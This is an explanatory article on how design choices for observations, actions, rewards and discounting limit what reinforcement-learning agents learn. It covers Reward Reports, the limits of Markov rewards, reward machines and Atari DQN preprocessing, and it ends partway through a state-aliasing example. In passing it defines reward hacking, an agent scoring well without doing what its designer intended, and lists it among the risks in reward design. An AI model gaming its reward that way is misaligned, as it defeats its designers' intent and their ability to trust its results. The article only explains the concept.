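# How rewards, actions and observations limit what a reinforcement-learning agent can learn

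## What decides which behaviours a learning agent can reach

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take, without being shown the right answer. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Engineers have used the method to play Atari games and Go, control the cooling of data centres and, more recently, train language models on mathematics problems.

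The program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. Before learning starts, people decide what the agent will observe, what it will be able to do and how it will be scored. These decisions don't specify a particular behaviour, but together they rule out most behaviours and make some of the remaining ones far more likely than others.

### The loop and its vocabulary

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) explains the basic loop with an imaginary video app. The app plays a video as soon as the user opens it, and moves to another when the user swipes or the video ends. Each choice of the next video is one turn of the loop.

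The *state*, written $s$, is the full situation of the environment at that moment. For the app, it includes everything about the user that affects what happens next, such as boredom and tiredness. The agent receives only part of this, the *observation* $o$, which for the app is a record of which videos the user watched and which they skipped. Textbooks often don't distinguish between the two. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), for example, uses $s$ for "a state or observation", which is misleading unless the agent observes the full state.

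The agent then picks an *action* $a$ from its *action space*, the set of actions available to it. For the app, an action is a choice of video. The *policy*, $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions given what it observes, and training changes this rule. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation, while a stochastic one gives each action a probability. "Behaviour" means what a policy does when it runs in its environment.

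After each action the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a *reward* $r$, a single number that comes from the *reward function*. Minutes watched would be a natural choice for the app. Training doesn't try to increase the next reward alone. It tries to increase the *return*, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

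The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts the later it arrives. Because returns usually depend partly on chance, researchers compare policies by their expected return, the average return over many runs.

Somebody has to choose the discount factor, and that choice can reverse which behaviour is best. Suppose the user is tired. If the app plays another video now, the user watches for 10 more minutes, then leaves and stays away. If it stops playback, it gains nothing now, but the user comes back and the app collects 20 minutes three steps later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, stopping is worth $20 \times 0.9^3 = 14.6$, which is more than 10. With $\gamma = 0.7$, it is worth only 6.9, so playing another video is better, even though the reward function is the same. Castro (2025) concludes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning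 Research* that the optimal policy is optimal only relative to a discount factor, and that if the same algorithm runs with two different discount factors, it isn't clear which of the resulting policies is better.

The same vocabulary fits a chatbot. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) treat the conversation so far as the state, the part of it that the language model can process at once as the observation, and the text of a reply as the action. A user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down can serve as the reward. They note that the fit is inexact because language models do not strictly meet the usual assumption that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next.

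### Four conditions on a learned behaviour

A behaviour appears in a trained agent and stays there only if the agent is able to perform it, the reward favours it, the agent discovers it during training, and further training doesn't remove it. Different design choices affect each of these conditions.

| Condition | What has to hold | Choices that bear on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The observations and actions permit the behaviour | What the agent observes, what it remembers, its action space |
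| Favoured | The behaviour earns a higher return than the alternatives | The reward function, the discount factor |
| Found | The agent tries the behaviour during training | The exploration method, the length of training, the starting situations |
| Kept | Later training does not erase the behaviour | What the agent trains on next, and any penalty on moving away from the old policy |

The app can learn to stop playing when the user is tired only if its designers gave it an action that stops playback. If the action exists and $\gamma$ is 0.7, the app can stop, but stopping has a lower return than playing another video. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, stopping has the highest return, but an app that never tries it never collects the 20 minutes, so it can't learn to stop. An app that did learn to stop may lose the habit when the company retrains it on a reward that counts only tonight's viewing.

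All four failures look alike from outside because the app keeps playing in each case, but they need different repairs. Longer training may help if the agent hasn't tried the behaviour yet. It won't add a missing action, and if the return favours playing on, it will only make the agent do so more reliably.

The columns of the table affect each other. Removing actions makes some behaviour unavailable, but it also leaves the agent fewer things to try, so it may find a good behaviour sooner. Designers often have this in mind when they remove actions.

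### Counting the policies that a design removes

A small example lets us count how many policies a small cut removes. In a simplified version of the video app, the user has four possible states (fresh, engrossed, bored or tired) and the agent has three actions (play the same topic, play a new topic, or stop). We assume for now that the agent observes the state exactly and has no memory. A deterministic policy then assigns one action to each state, so there are $3^4 = 81$ deterministic policies.

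Now suppose the designers remove the only signal that distinguishes a tired user from a bored one. Both skip videos, and the app observes only the skipping. The four states produce three observations, so the policy has three entries to fill in, and $3^3 = 27$ policies remain. The 54 lost policies are exactly those that treat bored and tired users differently. They include the one a considerate designer would probably have wanted, which offers a bored user a new topic and stops for a tired one.

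If the agent instead has the signal but no stop action, it has two possible actions in each of the four states, which leaves $2^4 = 16$ policies. A better reward function cannot recover the 65 lost policies, because the agent cannot carry them out. With neither the signal nor the stop action, $2^3 = 8$ policies remain, about a tenth of the original 81.

| Design | Observations | Actions | Deterministic policies |
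|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 4 | 3 | 81 |
| Bored and tired look alike | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| No stop action | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Both changes | 3 | 2 | 8 |

The number of possible policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of observations, so removing an action rules out a larger share of policies when there are more observations. Cutting three actions to two leaves about 20% of the policies with four observations and 0.03% with twenty.

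These percentages don't measure harm. Most of the 81 policies are useless (one stops exactly when the user is engrossed), and removing thousands of useless policies helps the agent. A cut does harm when it also removes a policy that somebody wanted. Memory can undo part of the damage, since an app that remembers how long the session has lasted might be able to tell tiredness from boredom. A stochastic policy could stop for some of the skipping users at random, but neither memory nor randomness can restore a missing action.

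A trained agent contains no record of the policies its designers removed. For example, all four designs allow the policy that repeats the topic for fresh and engrossed users and switches topic for bored and tired ones. An inspector who watches the app follow this policy can't tell whether training rejected stopping as a poor choice or stopping was never an option. The program itself may show that the agent has two possible outputs, but not that there used to be a third. To learn that, the inspector has to ask the designers or read what they wrote down at the time.

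### In what sense this is governance

Choosing an agent's observations, actions and rewards is governance in a modest sense, because the choice determines in advance what the system can do and tends to do, and it affects people who had no part in making it. It differs from a law in that a driver can break a speed limit and then dispute the fine, but users of an app with no stop action have no rule to break or contest.

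Gilbert and colleagues base their case on this difference. They argue that the main risks of most machine learning lie in a model's outputs, such as unfair decisions, and reviewers can examine those afterwards. In reinforcement learning, they argue, the risks enter when the designers specify the task, so review has to start there as well. They identify four choices that have public consequences.

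Scoping the horizon means deciding how far ahead the agent plans and how much of the world it takes into account. A self-driving car with too short a horizon may learn to slam on its brakes just before each stop sign. With too long a horizon, it may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or prepare for congestion miles ahead. Longer horizons may also require more data and lead to information moving between parties who would not ordinarily share it.

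Defining rewards risks reward hacking, in which the agent scores well without doing what the designer wanted. Pruning information means leaving out observations or actions to make learning easier. A car that only keeps a standard distance from everyone else is far easier to train than one that watches pedestrians' eyes for signs that they will cross. The paper's real-world example is Tesla's decision to run its Autopilot software on cameras alone. It criticises Tesla for not publishing how the change affected following distance, safety or liability. If such a system came to dominate the roads, the paper argues, public agencies might begin to rebuild them to suit its sensors, which it classes as regulatory capture.

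The remaining option is to train multiple agents together, so that each adapts to the others faster than a regulator can step in. The "flash crash" of 2010 illustrates the danger, as trading algorithms reacting to one another briefly caused a trillion-dollar market loss.

Much of this is prediction rather than evidence. The driving examples are largely hypothetical, the Tesla case comes from supervised learning (training on labelled examples), and the paper notes that the big social media sites of the time also relied mostly on supervised learning. The argument about who should decide what to reward is stronger. Specifying a reward, the paper says, "often amounts to a decision of public policy". One could object that a self-driving car company, with all its data, is better placed than a city council to work out what good driving in that city looks like. The paper answers that the company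 has no complete list of what matters beyond the road itself, and that politics is where people argue over which outcomes count as good. The argument is weaker where everyone already agrees on the goal. The paper concedes this for electricity grids, and sees no risk that reinforcement learning would reshape a grid if there is consensus on what it is for and whom it serves.

### Reward Reports and their uptake

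As a remedy, Gilbert and colleagues propose a document called a Reward Report. They modelled it on the "model card", which describes a trained model, and the "datasheet", which describes a dataset. A Reward Report describes the optimisation problem: what the system is designed to increase, over what horizon, with which observations and actions, and why the designers thought those choices appropriate. They also want it to list the features and reward measures that the designers considered and rejected, information that the trained agent in the counting example lacks.

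The later paper, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, turns the idea into a template with six parts:

- system details, such as who runs the system and over what dates its reward function is in force;
- optimisation intent, including the measures that enter the reward, the measures that the designers only monitor, and known cases of reward hacking in the field;
- the institutional interface, which covers who has a stake in the system and how they can contest its decisions;
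- implementation, from how the designers built the reward to which effects on the world they left outside the problem;
- evaluation, if possible with a comparison of the behaviour that other specifications would have produced;
- maintenance, with a schedule for revisiting the report, events that force an early update, and a changelog.

The paper presents the changelog as the key difference from earlier kinds of documentation, because it ties each change in the system to a date and a reason. The researchers wrote four example reports themselves, on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, the film-recommendation project MovieLens and the traffic-control project Flow. Meta's team helped with the BlenderBot 3 report.

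Few people outside the authors' own circle seem to use the reports. The project's website, Reward Reports, offers a template but names no outside adopter, and no company or regulator using the reports had come to light by October 2026. A company could keep such a report for internal use, but the incentives don't favour publishing it. Nathan Lambert, one of the authors, writes in *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, a Hugging Face course unit, that many of the most influential systems sit inside private companies that face little regulation, "so the burden of documentation falls on the public". Outsiders can describe what a system does, but they are badly placed to list the options its designers rejected.

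Parts of the idea appear in other proposals. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) asks medical researchers to publish an "evidence card" listing the available actions, the horizon, every component of the reward and the stakeholders who helped select them. *Rollout Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record of what an agent did in a finished run, but not of the reasons for the reward. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes an open registry where researchers share training environments as separate, versioned pieces of code. A reader could compare two versions and see that an action had been removed, but could not learn why, or identify options that nobody ever coded.

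Even a complete Reward Report would rest on the assumption that some reward function could express what the designers wanted. Researchers call the general form of this assumption the reward hypothesis. It holds that anything we mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. A small grid world is enough to test it.

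## A grid world with a task that no reward function can express

In a grid world, an agent can move left, right, up or down and observes only its coordinates, $(x, y)$. Its designer wants it to always move in the same direction, but does not mind which. This task is easy to state and follow, but no Markov reward (one that depends only on the current state, action and next state) makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives it as a simple example of a task that such rewards cannot express.

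In their thought experiment, Alice, a designer, has a task in mind and translates it into a reward function for Bob, a learning agent that tries to get the highest return it can. They ask whether a suitable reward function exists for every task Alice might choose.

### What counts as a task

The answer depends on what a task is, and Abel and colleagues consider three possibilities:

- *A set of acceptable policies.* Alice sorts the deterministic policies into good and bad. A reward function expresses the task if all the good policies share the highest return from the start state and every bad policy has a lower one. A looser version lets the good policies differ, as long as each of them beats every bad one.
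- *An ordering of policies.* Alice ranks some policies above others, and may leave some pairs unranked.
- *An ordering of trajectories.* Alice ranks possible runs of a fixed length. She might want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a subgoal within twenty.

A task could be defined more simply as a single best policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that a Markov reward can then express any task whose best policy is deterministic and does not change over time. Alice can give a reward of 1 for the action that the policy prescribes in each state and 0 for any other action. But this definition doesn't rank the other policies. In a grid with a goal and a fire, it doesn't settle whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. Training often ends before the agent finds the best policy, so Alice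 has reason to care which other policy she gets.

### Two states are enough

The smallest counterexample has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The agent starts in $s_0$, and both actions move it to the other state, so it alternates forever. Let $\pi_{ij}$ be the policy that takes $a_i$ in $s_0$ and $a_j$ in $s_1$. Alice wants the agent to take a different action in each state, so $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ are good, while $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$ are bad.

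Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the rewards for the two actions in $s_0$, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ the rewards for the two actions in $s_1$. The policy $\pi_{ij}$ collects $p_i, q_j, p_i, q_j$ and so on, so its return is

$$V_{ij} = p_i + \gamma q_j + \gamma^2 p_i + \gamma^3 q_j + \dots = \frac{p_i + \gamma q_j}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

Now add up the returns of the two good policies, and do the same for the two bad ones. Each pair uses each of the four rewards exactly once, so the totals are equal:

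$$V_{12} + V_{21} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \gamma (q_1 + q_2)}{1 - \gamma^2} = V_{11} + V_{22}$$

Suppose both good policies have the highest possible return, $V^*$. The returns of the two bad policies then add up to $2V^*$, and neither can be above $V^*$, so both must equal $V^*$. Any reward that makes the good policies optimal therefore makes the bad ones optimal too. No reward can express the looser version of the task either, because if each good policy had a higher return than each bad one, the good pair would have the larger total, but the two totals are equal.

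The right action in $s_1$ depends on what the agent does in $s_0$, but a Markov reward scores each choice on its own. A different discount factor doesn't help, because the two totals are equal for every $\gamma$. Abel and colleagues show that changing where the actions lead doesn't help either.

### What the coordinates leave out

No reward function can express the grid task, for a similar reason. Suppose the agent starts in a random cell and "always right" and "always up" both have the highest possible return. Then moving right and moving up are both best actions in every cell. An agent that takes a best action at every step gets the highest return, so zigzagging between right and up is also optimal. If all four one-direction policies are optimal, every action is a best action in every cell, so every policy is optimal.

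Alice can solve the problem by adding the previous move to the state, which becomes $(x, y, d)$. She gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent repeats $d$, and 0 when it turns or makes its first move. (Pushing against a wall counts as a move.) With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that never turns has a return of $0.9 / (1 - 0.9) = 9$. One that turns at its second move and then goes straight gets 8.1. An optimal policy may go right from one starting cell and up from another, but it never turns during a run. Alice can fix the two-state task in the same way, by adding the previous action to the state and rewarding the agent for switching actions.

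The new reward is still Markov, since it depends only on the current state and action, and the agent has the same four moves as before. Only the state description has changed. The agent that observed only $(x, y)$ could already go straight, but its state lacked the information Alice needed to reward it for doing so. What a reward can express therefore depends on what the designers put into the state.

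DeepMind's summary of *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) uses a grid with an obstacle in the middle. The agent should go all the way round it, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the agent was already going, which its coordinates don't show.

In a single, familiar grid, Alice could reasonably choose a direction herself. She can easily express "always right" with a reward function, and she loses nothing if she doesn't mind which direction the agent takes. Choosing for the agent makes less sense if she doesn't know which directions will be blocked, because she wanted to leave that decision to the agent.

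### A test for small tasks

For a finite environment whose workings Alice knows exactly, there is a procedure that finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it has five steps:

1. List the *fringe*, which consists of the bad policies that differ from some good policy in exactly one state.
2. For each good policy and each fringe policy, compute how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Call these numbers $\rho(s, a)$.
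3. Write each policy's return as the sum of $\rho(s, a) R(s, a)$ over all states and actions. The rewards $R(s, a)$ are the unknowns.
4. Require all good policies to have the same return, and every fringe policy to fall short of it by at least $\varepsilon$.
5. Use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find the rewards that make $\varepsilon$ as large as possible. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, these rewards express the task. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

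In the two-state example, the fringe consists of $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$. The fourth step requires $V_{11} + \varepsilon \le V_{12}$ and $V_{22} + \varepsilon \le V_{21}$. Adding these gives $V_{11} + V_{22} + 2\varepsilon \le V_{12} + V_{21}$. But $V_{11} + V_{22} = V_{12} + V_{21}$, so $\varepsilon$ can't be positive.

Checking only the fringe saves a lot of work. An environment with four states and three actions, like the video app, has 81 deterministic policies, but each policy has only eight neighbours that differ from it in one state. The shortcut relies on the standard theorem that any policy can be made optimal by changing its action in one state at a time, with each change improving the policy. Such a path from a bad policy into the good set must include a fringe policy. So if the good policies beat every policy in the fringe, they also beat every other bad policy.

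The theorem also shows why no reward function can express the grid task. If a reward function expresses a task, you must be able to get from any good policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through a bad policy. The four one-direction policies differ in every cell, so no such path connects them.

The procedure's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, as long as rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues found that when rewards are restricted to a finite set of values, the corresponding problem for policy orderings is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for large cases.

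### How often random tasks fail

Abel and colleagues ran the test on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the environment, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed from one another. Most of the environments had four states and three actions.

In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward function. The share of tasks that had one fell as the sets of good policies grew larger and as the policies within them became less alike. Tasks were expressible clearly more often in the looser version, which allows good policies to have different returns. So inexpressible tasks also occur outside hand-made puzzles. But the experiment can't show how often a designer would run into one, because it drew policies at random and nobody chooses tasks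 that way.

A second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that the procedure produces. It used a $4 \times 3$ grid from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, with one wall, a goal worth +1 and a fire worth −1. The agent slipped sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, an agent following them chose a safe sideways move and relied on slips to make progress.

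The researchers trained the agent with Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action in each state. Training lasted 250 episodes of 10 steps, and they repeated the experiment 50 times. With the reward from the linear program, the agent quickly learned one of the two cautious policies. With the textbook reward, it ended up slightly short of a perfect match. The linear program's reward was always likely to score higher, because the score measured closeness to the policies used to build that reward. Abel and colleagues say that neither reward is necessarily better, since they convey different objectives.

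### One reward for several environments

Alice may not know which environment Bob will face. Abel and colleagues prove that even when a task has a suitable reward function in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that works in all of them.

In their example, the agent moves from the start to $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, and should then always take $a_1$ in $s_1$ and $a_2$ in $s_2$. In one environment, $a_1$ keeps the agent where it is and $a_2$ switches the state. An agent that acts correctly ends up in $s_1$ and stays there, so Alice can give a reward of 1 for $s_1$ and −1 for $s_2$. The other environment swaps the effects of the actions, so an agent that acts correctly ends up in $s_2$ and Alice needs the opposite rewards.

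The proof assumes that rewards depend only on the state. If Alice can also reward actions, she can give a reward of 1 for $a_1$ in $s_1$ and for $a_2$ in $s_2$, which works in both environments. The example therefore doesn't establish a limit on Markov rewards in general, although Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for richer rewards.

Skalse and Abate find such cases among what they call *modal* tasks, which concern what the agent could do rather than what it does. One example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". In a known environment, a designer can list and penalise the states from which the agent can't return, but the list changes with the environment. Skalse and Abate prove that if a task really depends on what is possible, no single reward over states and actions ranks policies correctly in every environment. They argue that writing a new list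 for each environment defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is supposed to work in environments that the designer doesn't know in detail.

### When the reward hypothesis holds

Whether these examples refute the reward hypothesis depends on how we define a goal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, think it is a mistake to define a goal as a set of policies. If the goal already specifies the behaviour, the agent has little left to work out. They also find it unsatisfying that some of Abel and colleagues' examples depend on outcomes that can't occur, such as a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches.

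They instead define a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. Their main theorem lists five conditions on these preferences. Four are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and the fifth is new.

| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options are comparable, even if only as equally good | Refusing to compare justice with mercy |
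| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change which is better | Preferring an apple to a banana, but reversing the choice when each comes with the same chance of chocolate instead |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk of an accident, however small, for any gain |
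| Temporal $\gamma$-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures can weaken or remove a preference between them, but not create or reverse one | Wanting to continue in whichever direction the first step took |

The theorem states that a Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if all five conditions hold. The value $u$ of a history then breaks down step by step. If $t$ is one step and $h$ is everything after it,

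$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

The discount factor $\gamma(t)$ may differ from step to step, which makes the result more general than one for a fixed discount.

The grid task breaks the fifth condition. Alice has no preference between a future in which the agent only moves right and one in which it only moves up. But if both futures are preceded by a move right, she prefers the first, and if both are preceded by a move up, she prefers the second. According to the formula, a shared first step multiplies the difference in value between two futures by $\gamma(t)$, so a difference of zero has to remain zero.

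Without the fifth condition, the reward hypothesis still holds in a weak form. The four classical conditions already guarantee a value $u$ for every history, so the designer can define the reward for step $t$ after history $h$ as the change in value, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. Bowling and colleagues note that computing this reward requires, in general, a complete memory of the history.

Some later work, such as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), says that the theorem has settled the hypothesis and does not contest it on its own terms. Abel and Ho are more cautious in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026). Both worked on the 2021 paper, and Abel also worked on the 2023 one. They stress that the theorem depends on further choices, such as how to compare policies over infinitely long runs, and that other choices deserve study. Their survey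 lists eleven ways of representing goals and rates eight as more expressive than Markov reward.

Abel and Ho also restate the 2021 result too strongly. They write that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses, but the original theorem is only that some environments do. An environment with a single state is a counterexample to the stronger claim, because Alice can give a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others.

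### Safety, trade-offs and risk

A strict safety rule violates the continuity condition. Suppose Alice will not accept any risk of a fatal accident in exchange for better performance. Let an accident be worth $-M$, a good safe run 1 and a poor safe run 0. A good run with an accident probability of $\varepsilon$ is then worth $(1 - \varepsilon) - \varepsilon M$. This is worse than the poor safe run only if $\varepsilon$ is greater than $1/(M + 1)$. However large Alice makes the penalty, the agent will accept a small enough risk.

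*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that without continuity, the reward becomes a list of numbers in order of priority, and the agent considers a later number only when the earlier ones are tied. In this example, the agent would minimise the chance of an accident first and use performance only to break ties. A single number can still rank the policies the same way if the environment is fixed, there are finitely many policies, and $M$ is large enough. To choose $M$, though, Alice has to know the smallest difference in risk between any two of those policies.

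Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, it can't express rules such as "maximise whichever objective is doing worst" or "maximise one objective once another has reached a minimum level". Suppose the agent can gain one unit of either of two objectives at each step, and Alice wants to maximise the lower total. The better choice then depends on how much of each objective the agent has collected so far.

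Risk aversion poses a similar problem. Someone might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists describe such preferences with a utility function that rises more slowly as the payoff grows. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward can express such a utility function across all possible trajectories when $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, because any new reward that ranks the trajectories in the same order only rescales and shifts the old returns.

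The standard behind these results is demanding because a reward must rank all policies correctly, including stochastic ones, and getting the best policy right is not enough. Skalse and Abate defend this standard by arguing that training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy. Their conclusion is about what rewards can express, so it doesn't rule out learning these objectives in other ways, and specialised algorithms already exist for many of them.

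A reward with more than one number can also express the two-state task. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives a reward of $(1, -1)$ for $a_2$ and $(0, 0)$ for $a_1$. A policy is acceptable if its first return is at least 2 and its second is at least −8, so the discounted count of $a_2$ has to lie between 2 and 8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the count is 0 for $\pi_{11}$, about 4.7 for $\pi_{12}$, about 5.3 for $\pi_{21}$ and 10 for $\pi_{22}$, so the two good policies are acceptable and the other two are not.

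Miura proves that this approach works for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, unless a good and a bad policy visit the same states and actions equally often. The approach may need as many reward numbers as there are bad policies. Stochastic policies can also pass Miura's test without reliably alternating. For example, an agent that tosses a coin at every step passes because its discounted count is 5. More reward numbers wouldn't exclude it, because on average it takes each action in each state exactly as often as an even mixture of the two good policies.

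### Reward machines and the price of memory

In many of these tasks, the right action depends on something that happened earlier. The designer rarely needs the whole history, and a *reward machine* stores only the part that matters. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a small set of internal states with rules for moving between them when certain events occur. The machine's current state determines which reward function applies.

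In one example, an agent has to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine starts in state $u_0$ and moves to $u_1$ when the agent picks up the coffee. Entering the office gives a reward of 1 in $u_1$ and 0 in $u_0$, and stepping on a decoration ends the task without a reward. Because the reward for entering the office depends on the machine state, it is Markov only when the state includes both the agent's location and the machine state. Standard algorithms work once the agent observes both.

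The agent also needs the memory that the reward program keeps. In the direction task, an agent that observes only $(x, y)$ would earn 1 for moving right from a cell on one occasion and 0 for the same move on another, and it couldn't tell the two occasions apart. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019), an agent that overlooks such a dependence on history will behave suboptimally. The paper presents algorithms that learn which feature of the history to add to the state when the agent doesn't know the reward conditions in advance.

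Adding memory makes the problem larger. Russell and Norvig's grid has 11 open cells. A machine for the direction task needs five states, one for each previous direction and one for the start, so there are up to 55 combinations of cell and machine state. The number of deterministic policies rises from $4^{11}$, about 4 million, to $4^{55}$, about $10^{33}$. Storing the full history enlarges the problem far more, since ten moves in four directions already give more than a million sequences. A well-chosen summary of the history can avoid most of this growth. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows that combining objectives with different discount factors takes only one extra number per objective.

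A reward machine with finitely many states can't keep an unlimited count of how often the agent has visited a place. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that standard reward machines can't represent noisy rewards either, and proposes a version that can. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) criticises an earlier, more powerful design that let the reward depend on the entire trajectory, because in theory such a reward function would make the machine unnecessary.

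The main alternative is *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements such as "eventually reach the office and never touch a decoration". *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls reward machines less expressive than this logic because they can't specify properties of infinite sequences. But in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare how each method ranks policies and prove that each can express tasks that the other cannot. A logical formula is only true or false of a run, while a reward machine can give different amounts of reward for different runs. Of the 17 ways of specifying objectives that they compared, none was both among the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

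An agent that balances several objectives may need to remember how much reward it has collected for each so far. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out that such an agent still needs the reward signal, or a model of it, once it is in use. A company can usually switch the reward off when training ends, but here the reward is part of what the agent observes, and the learned policy can't run properly without it.

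## Atari: what the agent sees and how its score is counted

In the direction task, Alice got the behaviour she wanted by adding the previous move to the agent's state. People who train agents on video games similarly choose how much of the screen image to keep, how many past images to add, how often the agent may act and how to count its points.

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained an agent called the deep Q-network (DQN) on seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. DQN is a neural network trained with a form of Q-learning. It takes the screen as input and estimates the return of each of the 4 to 18 joystick actions available in a game. It averaged 168 points on Breakout, compared with 31 for an expert human player, but only 1,705 on Seaquest, compared with the human's 28,010.

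Atari is no longer a current test of ability. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, dates success across 57 games to 2020. The researchers behind DQN changed the pixels considerably before the network received them. The textbook describes DQN as learning from "the raw pixels", which is right in the sense that nobody told the network what a ball or a spaceship was.

### From the console to the network

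| Step | What the researchers did | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Replaced colours with brightness | Differences between equally bright colours |
| Shrinking | Reduced each picture from 210 × 160 to 110 × 84 pixels | Fine detail |
| Cropping | Kept an 84 × 84 region around the playing area | The 26 rows outside it |
| Stacking | Gave the network the last four pictures together | Everything older |
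| Frame skipping | Let the agent observe and act only on every fourth frame, repeating its last action in between | The frames in between, and any change of action during them |
| Reward clipping | Counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1 during training | The size of the gain or loss |

The first three steps cut each picture from 33,600 pixels to 7,056, mainly to save computation. The researchers made the pictures square because their software for graphics processors expected square inputs. Mnih and colleagues note, when describing rival methods, that many Atari games give each type of object its own colour, so converting to greyscale can remove useful information.

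Stacking gives the agent information that a single picture lacks, such as which way the ball is moving in Pong. In principle, the researchers treat the whole sequence of screens and actions so far as the state, but a network needs an input of fixed size, so they kept only the last four pictures. With a skip of four, the oldest is only a fifth of a second older than the newest.

The console produces 60 frames a second, but with frame skipping the agent chooses an action only every fourth frame, or 15 times a second. Because running the emulator takes much less computation than running the network, the agent can play roughly four times as many games in the same computing time. Frame skipping also reduces the number of action sequences the agent could try. With four actions, there are about $10^{36}$ possible sequences of 60 choices in a second, but only about a billion sequences of 15. However,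 the agent loses precise timing because it can no longer press a button for a single frame.

The researchers noticed that a skip of four made the lasers in Space Invaders invisible because of the rate at which they blink. They don't give the rate, but suppose the game draws an object only on even-numbered frames. An agent with a skip of four receives frames 1, 5, 9 and 13, so it never sees the object. With a skip of three it receives frames 1, 4, 7 and 10, so the object appears in every other picture. The researchers used a skip of three for this game, the only setting they changed for a particular game. With a skip of four, a longer stack would not have solved the problem, because none of its pictures would have contained a laser.

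The 2015 version of DQN, published in *Nature*, dealt with flicker more generally. Its method, reproduced in the reading notes *Paper 35* (2020), takes the higher colour value for each pixel from the current frame and the one before it. The console can display only a few moving objects at once, so some games draw certain objects on even frames and others on odd frames. Combining two consecutive frames captures both sets of objects.

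### Three cells in a row

Mnih and colleagues call many Atari situations "perceptually aliased" because the current screen isn't enough to tell them apart. *State aliasing* means that two different states produce the same observation. An agent without memory has to treat them alike, which can hurt its performance.

Three cells lie in a row in the order L, G, R. The agent starts in L or R with equal probability and can move left or right. Reaching G gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, while a move into an outer wall leaves the agent where it is. L and R look identical to the agent. The discount factor is 0.9.

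An agent that observes the full state moves right from L and left from R. It collects the reward on its first move, before any discounting, so its return is 1.

Suppose the agent can't tell L from R but has one bit of memory, which records whether it has already moved. It can move right first and then, if it isn't in G, move left. It earns 1 from L and 0.9 from R, where the reward comes a step later, for an average of 0.95. More memory wouldn't raise this average, because the agent has nothing useful to remember before its first move.

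Without memory, the agent can toss a coin at every step. Half the time it reaches G immediately. Otherwise it is back where it began, one step later. Its expected return $V$ therefore satisfies

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 0.9\,V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{0.5}{0.55} \approx 0.91$$

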